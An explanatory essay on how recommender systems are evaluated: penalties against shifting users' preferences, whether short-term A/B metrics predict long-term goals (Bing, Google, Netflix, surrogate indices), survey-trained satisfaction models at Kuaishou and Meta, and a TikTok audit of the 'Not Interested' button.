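Judging whether a change in someone's preferences is suspicious requires a baseline. One baseline is the preferences the person started with. The other is the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalised system chooses items to maximise the sum of their value under the person's preferences at the time and their value under each baseline.

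They tested this on artificial users who tend to drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The table compares three recommenders that trained directly on these users.

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of choice | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

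The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items had no value by the users' original standards. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level. The paper calls the reduction slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The myopic recommender also shifted preferences, though less.

The method still ranked the recommenders correctly when the researchers judged them with the trained network instead of the users' true preferences. But the network made the unpenalised long-horizon system look safer than it was, scoring it 1.28 and 2.05 on the two baselines when its true scores were slightly negative.

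Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewarded shifting users' preferences, so the test can't show how often a real service would reward it. Measuring against either baseline also penalises welcome changes. Someone who comes to love opera through a recommender has moved away from their original tastes, and a random feed might never have shown them any opera.

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. They cite experiments in which changing what people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences. In the later experiment on X, the ranked feed also shifted some political opinions. These results show that feeds can change people, but not that recommenders do so because it increases engagement. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign users to a recommender trained on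 either long-run engagement or the next click, and measure how much their tastes change under each.

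## How can an experiment show that a short-term metric predicts a long-term goal?

Companies use proxy metrics both to train a system and to decide which version to launch. An A/B test of a new ranking formula usually ends within weeks, but the company wants to know whether people will still be using the service in six months. If the metric used to judge these tests is wrong, the error can affect every change the company makes.

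*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who attended a workshop on this problem. Tests typically last between three days and three months, and platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 of them a year. The participants agreed that platforms can't run ordinary tests long enough to observe the outcomes they care about most. Instead, platforms measure clicks, comments or return visits for a short time and extrapolate.

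### A bug that raised revenue

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant beside the bad results. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success when judged by those goals.

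To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users go into each group, so a test can reveal differences only in the other two factors. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it falls both when people find an answer quickly and when they give up. The experimenters preferred sessions per user, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

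Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. A bug raises the number of queries per session to 2.4 but causes users to skip one session in 20. Queries per user rise from 20 to 22.8 a month, a gain of 14%, while sessions per user fall by 5%.

Bing later made its results less relevant on purpose. According to Sigerson and colleagues, people worked harder to refine their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This supports the team's choice of sessions per user as its metric. But because people lost confidence gradually, a short test could miss the harm even with that metric.

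### How Google measured the effect of its ads

Showing more ads on a results page can raise revenue at once, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this ads blindness and the opposite change ads sightedness. They found that running an ordinary A/B test for months did not isolate either change. The immediate effect of showing different ads varies with the season and with other system updates, and these variations can be larger than the slow change in people's habits.

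The researchers showed two groups different ads for about three months, keeping the same users, identified by browser cookies, in each group. They then showed both groups the same ads. If one group still clicked less, the cause had to be what its members had seen earlier. The researchers also showed both groups the same ads before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

This design gives no result until the test is over, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the experimental version, for that day only, to a new random set of users who normally saw the ordinary ads. Both these users and the long-term group saw the same version that day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with it. The daily difference between the groups therefore tracked how people's habits changed during the test. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click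 changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

Suppose extra ads raise clicks per search by 5% immediately, but people's willingness to click then falls by 8% over three months. Clicks per search end up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of their original level, a loss of 3.4%. A two-week test would mostly show the gain.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the change in their behavior. They measured quality by how relevant an ad was and how good the page it linked to was, and built a model that predicts the long-term effect from metrics available in a short test. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to put more weight on satisfaction after an ad click. It later cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

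The study is unusually strong evidence because it measured the long-term change directly, in randomly assigned groups. The predictive model is less certain because each three-month study supplied only one data point. The method also follows only people who keep their cookies for months, although this bias is unlikely to be related to ad quality. Willingness to click on ads is a narrow outcome, since someone can be delighted with a search engine and never click an ad.

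### What makes a metric a surrogate

A surrogate is a short-term outcome that can replace a long-term one in judging a treatment, which here means a change to the system. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for mortality. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogate, so correlation between the two outcomes is not enough. A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart would violate this condition.

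A single metric rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Let S be a person's short-term metrics, X what the company knew about them before the test, and Y the long-term outcome. Then

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

which is the average long-term outcome among people in older data who had the same S and X. The estimated long-term effect is the average index for people who got the new version minus the average for those who got the old one.

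For example, a news app might use the number of days someone opens it in their first week to predict whether they will still be reading after six months.

| Days opened in the first week | Past readers still reading after six months | Readers with the old version | Readers with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| 2–4 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 5–7 | 80% | 20% | 25% |

The average index is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 44% for the old version and 47% for the new one. After a week, the app's engineers can therefore estimate a gain of 3 percentage points.

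*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this calculation. Random assignment guarantees the first, that the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment, but not the other two. The second is that once we know S and X, also knowing which version a person used would not help us predict Y. The third is that S and X predict Y in the experiment just as they did in the older data.

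Athey and colleagues applied the index to a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full results. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome unrelated to the short-term metrics. However, these standard errors don't account for the risk that the assumptions are false.

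### When the metric rises and the goal falls

Suppose half of the app's readers have a lot of free time and half have little. Those with more time tap more stories and are more likely to stay, but tapping itself has no effect on whether anyone stays. The app then introduces sensational headlines, which lead each reader to tap 5 more stories a week but make some readers distrust the app and leave.

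| | Taps per week, before | Still reading after six months, before | Taps per week, after | Still reading after six months, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 20 | 80% | 25 | 76% |
| Little free time | 5 | 40% | 10 | 36% |
| All readers | 12.5 | 60% | 17.5 | 56% |

Before the change, the two groups differed by 15 taps and 40 percentage points of retention, or about 2.7 points per tap. An index built on this pattern predicts that 5 more taps will raise retention by 13 points, to 73%, but retention falls to 56%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) also gives an example in which engagement rises while retention falls.

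The prediction in the example had two problems. First, free time affected both taps and retention, which created a misleading correlation. If the app's team knew how much free time each reader had, they could compare readers with similar amounts, find that taps did not predict retention, and correctly ignore the extra taps. Second, the harm came through distrust rather than taps, so the team would then predict no change and still miss the 4-point fall. Adding a measure of distrust to the index could fix this second problem, but adding more measures of engagement would not.

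Evidence from companies is mixed. Pandora, a music service, varied the number of ads its listeners heard for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that many standard methods for recovering the long-term effects from ordinary user data gave biased estimates, some of them in the wrong direction. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), by contrast, a surrogate index gave nearly the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing rule, so combining the short-term data into a forecast was better than maximising it directly.

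A permanent ranking change also continues to affect people after the two-week test ends, so its whole effect can't come through their behaviour during the test.

### How often do short tests mislead?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked a simple index against the results of longer tests at Netflix. The tests covered 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used each member's first 14 days of data on a metric to predict that member's daily average over 63 days. The forecast and the actual 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

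That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because always predicting "no effect" would also have been right for the nearly four in five versions that had no significant effect at two months. The first 14 days also count towards the 63-day average, which makes agreement more likely. The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions a team would have launched based on the forecast, 79% were significantly better at two months and none was significantly worse. They included 65% of all the versions that were significantly better.

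Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss some improvements, because Netflix could run more of them. Netflix would need about 50% more tests to find as many good changes as it would with longer tests, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones and cost little to test.

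Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that effects rarely change direction over time. But their size often changes. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. If it builds up along an exponential curve, a two-week test will show about 30% of the long-term effect.

The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected are especially relevant to user satisfaction, because several involve changes to the quality of what people see.

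| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group | After one month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group |

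A company that relied on the early results would have made the wrong decision in all three cases, even if it cared only about long-term engagement. We don't know how common such reversals are. The participants suspected that published work overstates how common they are because they make interesting papers. But companies tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so they may miss changes that start badly and later prove good.

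### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long tests can check how often changes that raised a short-term metric also raised the long-term goal. This is better evidence than a correlation across users, because random assignment gives both groups in a test roughly the same amount of free time.

But the match is never exact. By chance, one group will contain slightly more people with time to spare, which raises both its taps and its retention. Across many tests, these accidents make the two metrics appear to move together:

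covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose a company has tested many clickbait headlines, and their true effects on taps and retention have a covariance of −1. If the sampling errors have a covariance of +4, the measured effects will have a covariance of +3. The company will conclude that more taps mean better retention, when the opposite is true.

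Larger tests help because sampling error shrinks as the number of users grows. With 16 times as many users in each test, the error term falls to 0.25 and the measured covariance is −0.75, which has the right sign. Running more tests of the same size only makes the +3 more precise.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, correct the problem by subtracting the error term from the observed covariance, which leaves an estimate of the true covariance. A company can estimate the error term accurately from its millions of individual users. They tested this on 96 comparisons from Netflix. With only one million users per test, the apparent relationship between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the error reduced the typical bias by about 63%.

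Another solution is to split each test's users at random into two halves, and measure the effect on taps in one half and on retention in the other. Chance differences between the test groups in the first half then don't affect the retention result from the second.

Neither method makes the proxy a complete surrogate. If a change also affects retention in some other way, the corrected relationship describes only the effect that passes through the proxy. Even this description is accurate only if the size of the other effect is unrelated to the change's effect on the proxy. That is doubtful for clickbait, because stronger headlines may attract more taps and also cause more distrust.

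### Choosing a metric to suit the size of the test

A metric that follows the goal closely may be too noisy to use in a small test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, a study from Google, put both considerations into one formula:

proxy quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

The correlation is between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term goal. Noise is the variance of the sampling error in the proxy's measured effect, and signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from one test to another. In a hypothetical small test, the ratio of noise to signal is 0.4 for clicks and 8 for return visits. With ten times as many users, the ratios fall to 0.04 and 0.8.

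| Metric | Correlation of true effects | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test, and return visits are better in the large one. A weighted combination of the two can do better than either alone, and its weights should also depend on the size of the test.

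Tripuraneni and colleagues tried their method on 307 A/B tests of a recommender, combining three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. Under the model's assumptions, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the goal have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Although that average includes many changes with almost no effect, for which the sign hardly matters, even this carefully built proxy was only modestly informative about any one test.

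Sometimes a company can measure the goal during the test, but not precisely. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) suggests using a weighted average of the measured effects on the proxy and on the goal. Its example is a Netflix testing programme that aimed to increase plays and used clicks as the proxy. In 15 past tests covering 50 new versions, about 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had a significant effect on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users in each group, the best blend used clicks alone. At 5 million, the typical size, it gave clicks 52% of the weight and plays 48%. At 25 million, it gave plays about 90%.

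Chou's simulations also show a danger in relying on the proxy alone. With larger tests, the company launched more of the changes that did nothing for the goal. A large test reliably detects that a change raises clicks, and the decision rule treats that increase as success.

Companies can also test a decision rule by estimating how much they would have gained by always using it. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, note that a simple calculation overstates the gain, because a rule picks some winners by luck. To correct for this, they divided each test's users into parts, chose the winner using all but one part, and measured its benefit on the remaining part. On 123 past tests, a rule using a new proxy would have increased gains in Netflix's main metric by an estimated 33%. The p-values, 0.07 to 0.09, were just above the usual 0.05 threshold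 for significance, but the change was easy to make and Netflix adopted the rule.

A proxy that worked in past tests can still fail once teams start trying to raise it, as Goodhart's law predicts. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a strong link between using an app on day 7 and using it on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, use on day 7 will rise, but for a different reason. An index built on notification tests may likewise be useless for ranking tests. The participants generally preferred simple metrics to elaborate indices, partly because colleagues stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it moved. They also concluded that a company can't validate any index without running at least some long tests.

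### Retention is still a proxy

In most of these studies, the long-term goal is something the business wants, such as retention or revenue. A longer test gives people time to react to what they see, so it can reveal harms that eventually drive them away. Google's ad study and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both show the value of waiting. But a longer test won't reveal harms that people put up with. For example, people may return out of habit, and a subscriber may keep paying because they forgot to cancel.

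A perfect surrogate for retention would have the same blind spot. Short tests also include too many heavy users and miss people who don't visit during the test, some of whom may have stayed away because they were dissatisfied.

Y in the surrogate index formula doesn't have to be retention. A company could ask people after six months whether the app had been worth their time, use their answers as Y, and find out which short-term metrics predict them. If the company instead chose a survey question because it predicts retention, retention would still be the goal. The company would need answers from many people in many long tests, and the people who had already left would be the hardest to reach.

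## Can surveys and user controls correct the proxy?

A company can ask people whether they are satisfied, but people answer questions about only a tiny share of what they watch. A ranking system needs an answer for every item it might show each person, including items nobody has seen yet. Several platforms therefore train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict the rest. Some also let people correct the feed with buttons such as "Not interested" or, more recently, with written instructions.

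### From a survey to a ranking score

The platform first attaches a short question to a random sample of impressions, because asking only about videos people finished would tell it nothing about the ones they swiped away.

It then corrects for people who ignore the question. Suppose the news app asks 1,000 heavy readers and 1,000 light readers whether a story was worth reading.

| | Heavy readers | Light readers |
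|---|---|---|
| Asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 100 | 20 |
| Said yes | 70 | 8 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 |
| Weighted yes answers | 700 | 400 |

Of the 120 people who answered, 65% said yes. But heavy readers gave most of the answers, and they like the app more. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate gives 1,100 yes answers out of 2,000, or 55%. The same method, inverse propensity weighting, corrects clicks for position, but there the weights use the chance that a person looked at an item rather than the chance that they answered a survey. The survey correction works only if the people in each group who answer resemble those who don't. If annoyed readers are the most likely to close the survey, 55% is still too high, and weights based on reading habits can't correct it.

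Next, the company trains a small model to predict the answer from what it knows about the person and the item. Finally, it adds the prediction to the ranking score, alongside the predicted likes, replies and viewing time.

*SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied this design at Kuaishou. The data contained 62,026 questionnaire answers from one week in 2023, of which 17,854 (29%) were negative. Many of the negative answers were about videos the person had watched long enough for the platform to count as clicked. *SAQRec* weighted each answer by the inverse of the estimated chance of getting it, trained a satisfaction model on the weighted answers, and used that model's predictions as labels for views without an answer. Late in training, it also mixed the main model's predictions into these labels.

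The offline test measured how well the system could pick the video a person clicked next from among 99 random ones. The system did worse without the weighting, so survey answers help predict clicks. That is useful to the company but is not evidence of greater satisfaction. In a seven-day A/B test, watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback both rose.

*USM* (2024) describes TikTok's version, which focuses on bad experiences. Negative feedback is scarce, so ranking models tend to give more weight to positive signals. The surveys supply some of the missing negative feedback.

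### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day Meta asks people in a random sample of viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale of 1 to 5, and Meta reduces the answers to yes or no for training. The survey model is a thin layer on top of the main ranking model, and its inputs include the main model's predictions of what the viewer will do.

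Meta compared the new model with the rules it had been using to infer people's interests from their behaviour. With the new model, precision (the share of videos picked as matches that viewers agreed were matches) rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall (the share of true matches found) rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together, these figures imply that viewers rated about 39% of the surveyed videos as a match. The two methods would perform roughly as follows for every 1,000 answers.

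| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correct picks | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, so the old rules were slightly better than chance. Predicting "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the old rules were. The comparison favours the new model, because it learned from survey answers and the old rules did not. Even so, it shows that a company may record everything people watch and still know little about their interests.

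In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. If 39% of ratings were high before the change, the increase would bring that share to about 41%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

The rise in ratings is better evidence of satisfaction than a rise in watch time, because viewers said that the videos suited them better. But a video can match someone's interest in celebrity gossip and still be one they wish they had skipped. Engagement rose too, so the test can't show how much engagement Meta would give up for better ratings.

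### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another study from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions on a large video feed. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked people in 18 countries either whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The surveys appeared at random, whether the person had watched or skipped the video.

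The researchers then tested which answers helped predict whether the person would return to watch videos the next day. Their baseline model already included each person's past 28 days of use, their activity that day and their reaction to the video.

| Information in the model | Survey answers | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | none | 78.0% | 73.0% |
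| Plus likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus match with interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, partly because it asks people to forecast what the model is trying to predict. Someone about to go on holiday knows they won't open the app tomorrow, and may answer "unlikely" however good the video was. Records of past use can account for a steady habit, but not for things only the user knows.

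Asking whether a video was worth someone's time comes closer to measuring satisfaction, but the answers did not improve the prediction of next-day return. They were still related to the answers about returning, with a correlation of 0.63 when the researchers averaged people's answers by topic. One worthwhile video among dozens may have little effect on whether someone opens the app the next day. It may matter more over months. Facebook similarly needed a year to see the benefit of sending fewer notifications. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicts next-day return would still discard the question about value.

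The question about returning also seems to mean different things for different kinds of video. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, the answers correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51).

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict a "likely" or "very likely" answer, leaving out neutral answers. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted probability is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. Videos in between keep their old scores. The table shows the main results of a 14-day A/B test.

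| Metric | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

A rise of 0.030% is three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. The falls in reports and other complaints are far larger, so the model seems to have worked mainly by removing videos that people objected to, although the survey question was about coming back. This benefits viewers in a way that could easily go unnoticed in total watch time. The model's design partly explains the falls, because its inputs include signs of negative feedback. The test did not measure whether people gave better survey answers, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks can't establish longer-run value.

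### Do survey answers agree with behaviour?

Surveys are worth running only if they reveal something that behaviour doesn't. Bakhshi and colleagues tested this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between survey answers about returning and each engagement signal they tried was below 0.15, and they concluded that the answers were largely independent of behaviour.

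Li and colleagues at Kuaishou asked people "Are you satisfied with this video?" and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. People who answered "Satisfied" had engaged with the video significantly more than they usually did, and those who answered "Dissatisfied" significantly less. The researchers call this correlation strong and treat it as evidence that the answers are valid.

Much of the disagreement could come from the measures. Suppose half of viewers are satisfied with a video, and 20% of the satisfied viewers like it, compared with 5% of the rest. A chart of average like rates would show a fourfold difference. But most satisfied viewers don't tap "like", so the absence of a like is only weak evidence of dissatisfaction, and the mutual information between liking and satisfaction is only 0.04 bits out of a possible 1. Any rare action has low mutual information with satisfaction. If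 people share 1% of videos, for example, the mutual information between sharing and anything else can't exceed about 0.08 bits.

A value below 0.15 does not prove independence, even for common behaviours. For two quantities that follow bell curves, it allows a correlation as high as 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the units. Both research teams could therefore have found the same moderate relationship and described it differently.

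The survey questions also differ. Satisfaction with a video should be closely tied to what the viewer does with it, while the likelihood of returning also depends on the viewer's habits and plans.

Differences between the samples probably don't explain the disagreement. Kuaishou's answers don't include people who swipe away at once. Behaviour and dissatisfaction should agree most clearly in those cases, so leaving them out should weaken the correlation. However, the few people who answer may be unusual, because someone who pauses to tap "Satisfied" while a video is playing may also be the kind of viewer who taps "like". Settling the matter would require asking the same random sample both questions and calculating both measures.

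A strong correlation also makes the survey's value less clear, because a model could then learn most of what the survey measures from behaviour. Li and colleagues' A/B tests suggest that the survey adds a little. Their separate channel for survey answers learns from pairs of videos, one satisfying and one not, and then steers the main model towards the satisfying one. Over seven days in two parts of the app, "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5%, and retention by 0.04%.

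### Training on ratings or on actions

Few experiments have directly compared a recommender trained on explicit feedback with one trained on behaviour. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison on MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose users rate an unusually large number of films. In 2017 the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,508 volunteers to one of six recommenders and followed them for a month.

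One recommender predicted star ratings. Another used the same type of model to predict positive actions: opening a film's page, adding it to a wishlist or rating it at least four stars. A third combined both predictions and kept adjusting their weights based on how people reacted.

| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1* | 14.1* |
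| Further pages of recommendations viewed | 41.8 | 72.6* | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7%* | 13.3%* |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2%* | 4.9%* |
| Average satisfaction answer | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the recommender trained on ratings. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 stars or less and taps on "not interested".

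Training on actions doubled the positive reactions and more than doubled the negative ones, but satisfaction did not change significantly. A company that counted all interactions would have seen a large improvement. People also looked through 74% more pages of recommendations. Across the whole experiment, people who browsed more pages tended to be less satisfied, so the extra browsing may have been a search for something better. The blend kept most of the added activity without a significant increase in browsing. When Zhao and colleagues added a film's age and popularity to the blend, the extra browsing came back.

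The satisfaction result is weak evidence that the recommenders were equally good. Only about 60 people per recommender answered the question, so a difference of a third of a point could easily have gone undetected. "Actions" also included high ratings, so the comparison was between ratings alone and a mixture of ratings and implicit feedback.

Another of the six recommenders learned to choose films that had preceded a return visit within a week. It did not bring people back more often, and people tended to rate its suggestions as less accurate and less attractive, though the differences in ratings were not significant. With about 250 users per recommender, the experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the one Meta found.

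### Inferring satisfaction without asking

Some researchers try to infer satisfaction from behaviour with few or no survey answers. YouTube's model for Shorts, described earlier, treats survey answers as one of several imperfect measurements of a hidden preference. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, go further by not specifying what most of the signals mean.

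They assume that each person is satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied with an item, and expresses each state in the same way for every item. One reader might tap "like" when satisfied, while another reads to the end and taps nothing. If this assumption holds, the item affects a person's reaction only through how they feel about it.

The method therefore trains a model to predict which item the app showed, given the person and their reaction. Suppose the app picks one of ten stories at random, so each has a 10% chance. If a reader scrolls past, as they do with most stories, the model's estimate stays near 10% for each. If they tap "like", its estimate for the chess column might rise to 40%.

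The method infers a strong feeling whenever the probability of the item actually shown more than doubles. The threshold comes from a second assumption, that people are indifferent more than half the time when items are random. By Bayes' rule,

P(item | indifferent) = P(item) × P(indifferent | item) ÷ P(indifferent)

The middle factor is at most 1 and the last is more than one half, so indifference can at most double an item's probability. A jump from 10% to 40% must mean the reader either loved or hated the story.

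The system needs one definitely negative signal, such as a tap on "dislike", to tell strong liking from strong dislike. It gives that signal a score of −1 and other strong reactions a positive score, then learns from the pattern which items people dislike without saying so. In a simulation where dissatisfied users tapped "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item, the method still learned what they wanted.

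Maghakian and colleagues also tried the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The table compares two versions with the company's hand-tuned system, which has a value of 1. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or not | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |
| Satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |

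The two-state version raised dislikes by about a third. It detected strong reactions but counted them all as positive, the same error a feed makes when it counts an angry reply as interest. Adding the third state removed most of the damage, but none of the remaining differences from the hand-tuned system is statistically clear.

The assumption about expression is doubtful for real people, who may save a recipe they like but forward a joke they like. The method would then have trouble telling whether an action reflects the kind of item or the person's feeling about it. The test on real data also measured success by clicks, likes and dislikes, so it can't confirm that the inferred state was satisfaction.

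### A predicted answer is still a proxy

A survey-trained system adds a model's prediction of viewers' survey answers to a video's score. The model often bases this prediction on the same engagement predictions that the survey was supposed to correct. If two videos have the same predicted likes, shares and viewing time, and the same values for every other input, Meta's layer gives them the same score, even if one leaves people feeling cheated.

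This is a serious limitation, but the survey can still change the ranking substantially. In the earlier example with X's weights, the order of two posts depended on the reply weight. Behavioural data couldn't show what that weight should be, but survey answers can. If people tend to give low ratings to posts they are likely to reply to, the trained layer will give predicted replies a low or negative weight. Engagement still supplies the inputs, but users' judgments, rather than an engineer's guess, determine how much each one counts.

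One alternative is to predict survey answers from the content. *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, thenote.app's summary of a Pinterest post, describes how the image-sharing site asks users to rate pictures and trains a model to predict the ratings from numerical descriptions of the images. A model with only those inputs can't use popularity as a sign of quality. But it also can't account for differences in users' tastes, and a good-looking picture may be of no use to anyone.

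Goodhart's law also applies to predicted answers. A feed that promotes videos with high predicted satisfaction will favour those for which the prediction is too high. The company can detect this by continuing to survey random impressions and comparing the real answers with the predictions. In the A/B tests on Reels and at Kuaishou, a check of this kind showed that actual answers improved as well as predicted ones. The check is even more important for a system that trains partly on its own predictions, as the 2024 Kuaishou model does, because its errors can reinforce themselves.

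Even fresh survey answers can mislead if the survey asks the wrong question. All the surveys on video feeds described here ask about one video, while or moments after the person watches it. In the terms of the two-selves model, the impulsive self may be answering. Someone can be satisfied with each of 40 videos and still regret spending the evening on them. Bakhshi and colleagues suggest surveying whole sessions, which would come closer to the reflective self's judgment but would give the recommendation model much less information about which video caused a low rating.

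### Telling the feed directly

User controls avoid the problem of prediction, at least for the people who use them, but the platform decides how much weight to give them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured this on TikTok with automated accounts. They gave an account an apparent interest in a topic by having it watch videos about it, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, any large difference between their later feeds was probably due to what each account did next.

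In a test with cooking videos, two accounts kept watching them, two skipped them within two seconds, and two marked them "Not Interested".

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Marked "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the unwanted videos by 47.5%, and the button cut them by 84.4%, to about the level of an account with no history. The researchers then ran 15 longer trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. This is a strong result for explicit feedback because the accounts that used the button watched each video before marking it, and TikTok's system still gave the stated preference more weight than the viewing time.

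The effect did not always last. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting to the topic and started watching it again. The topic returned in 11 of 15 trials for accounts that had only skipped, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. It returned in 5 of 15 trials for accounts that had used the button.

Whether recent viewing should override an old instruction depends on the person. Someone who has taken up cooking again would want their feed to reflect that. Someone who is trying to stop gambling, but watches a few betting videos in a weak moment, would want the feed to keep following their earlier instruction. The logs look the same in both cases, so a system that lets recent viewing override old instructions would act on the second person's impulse rather than their stated wish.

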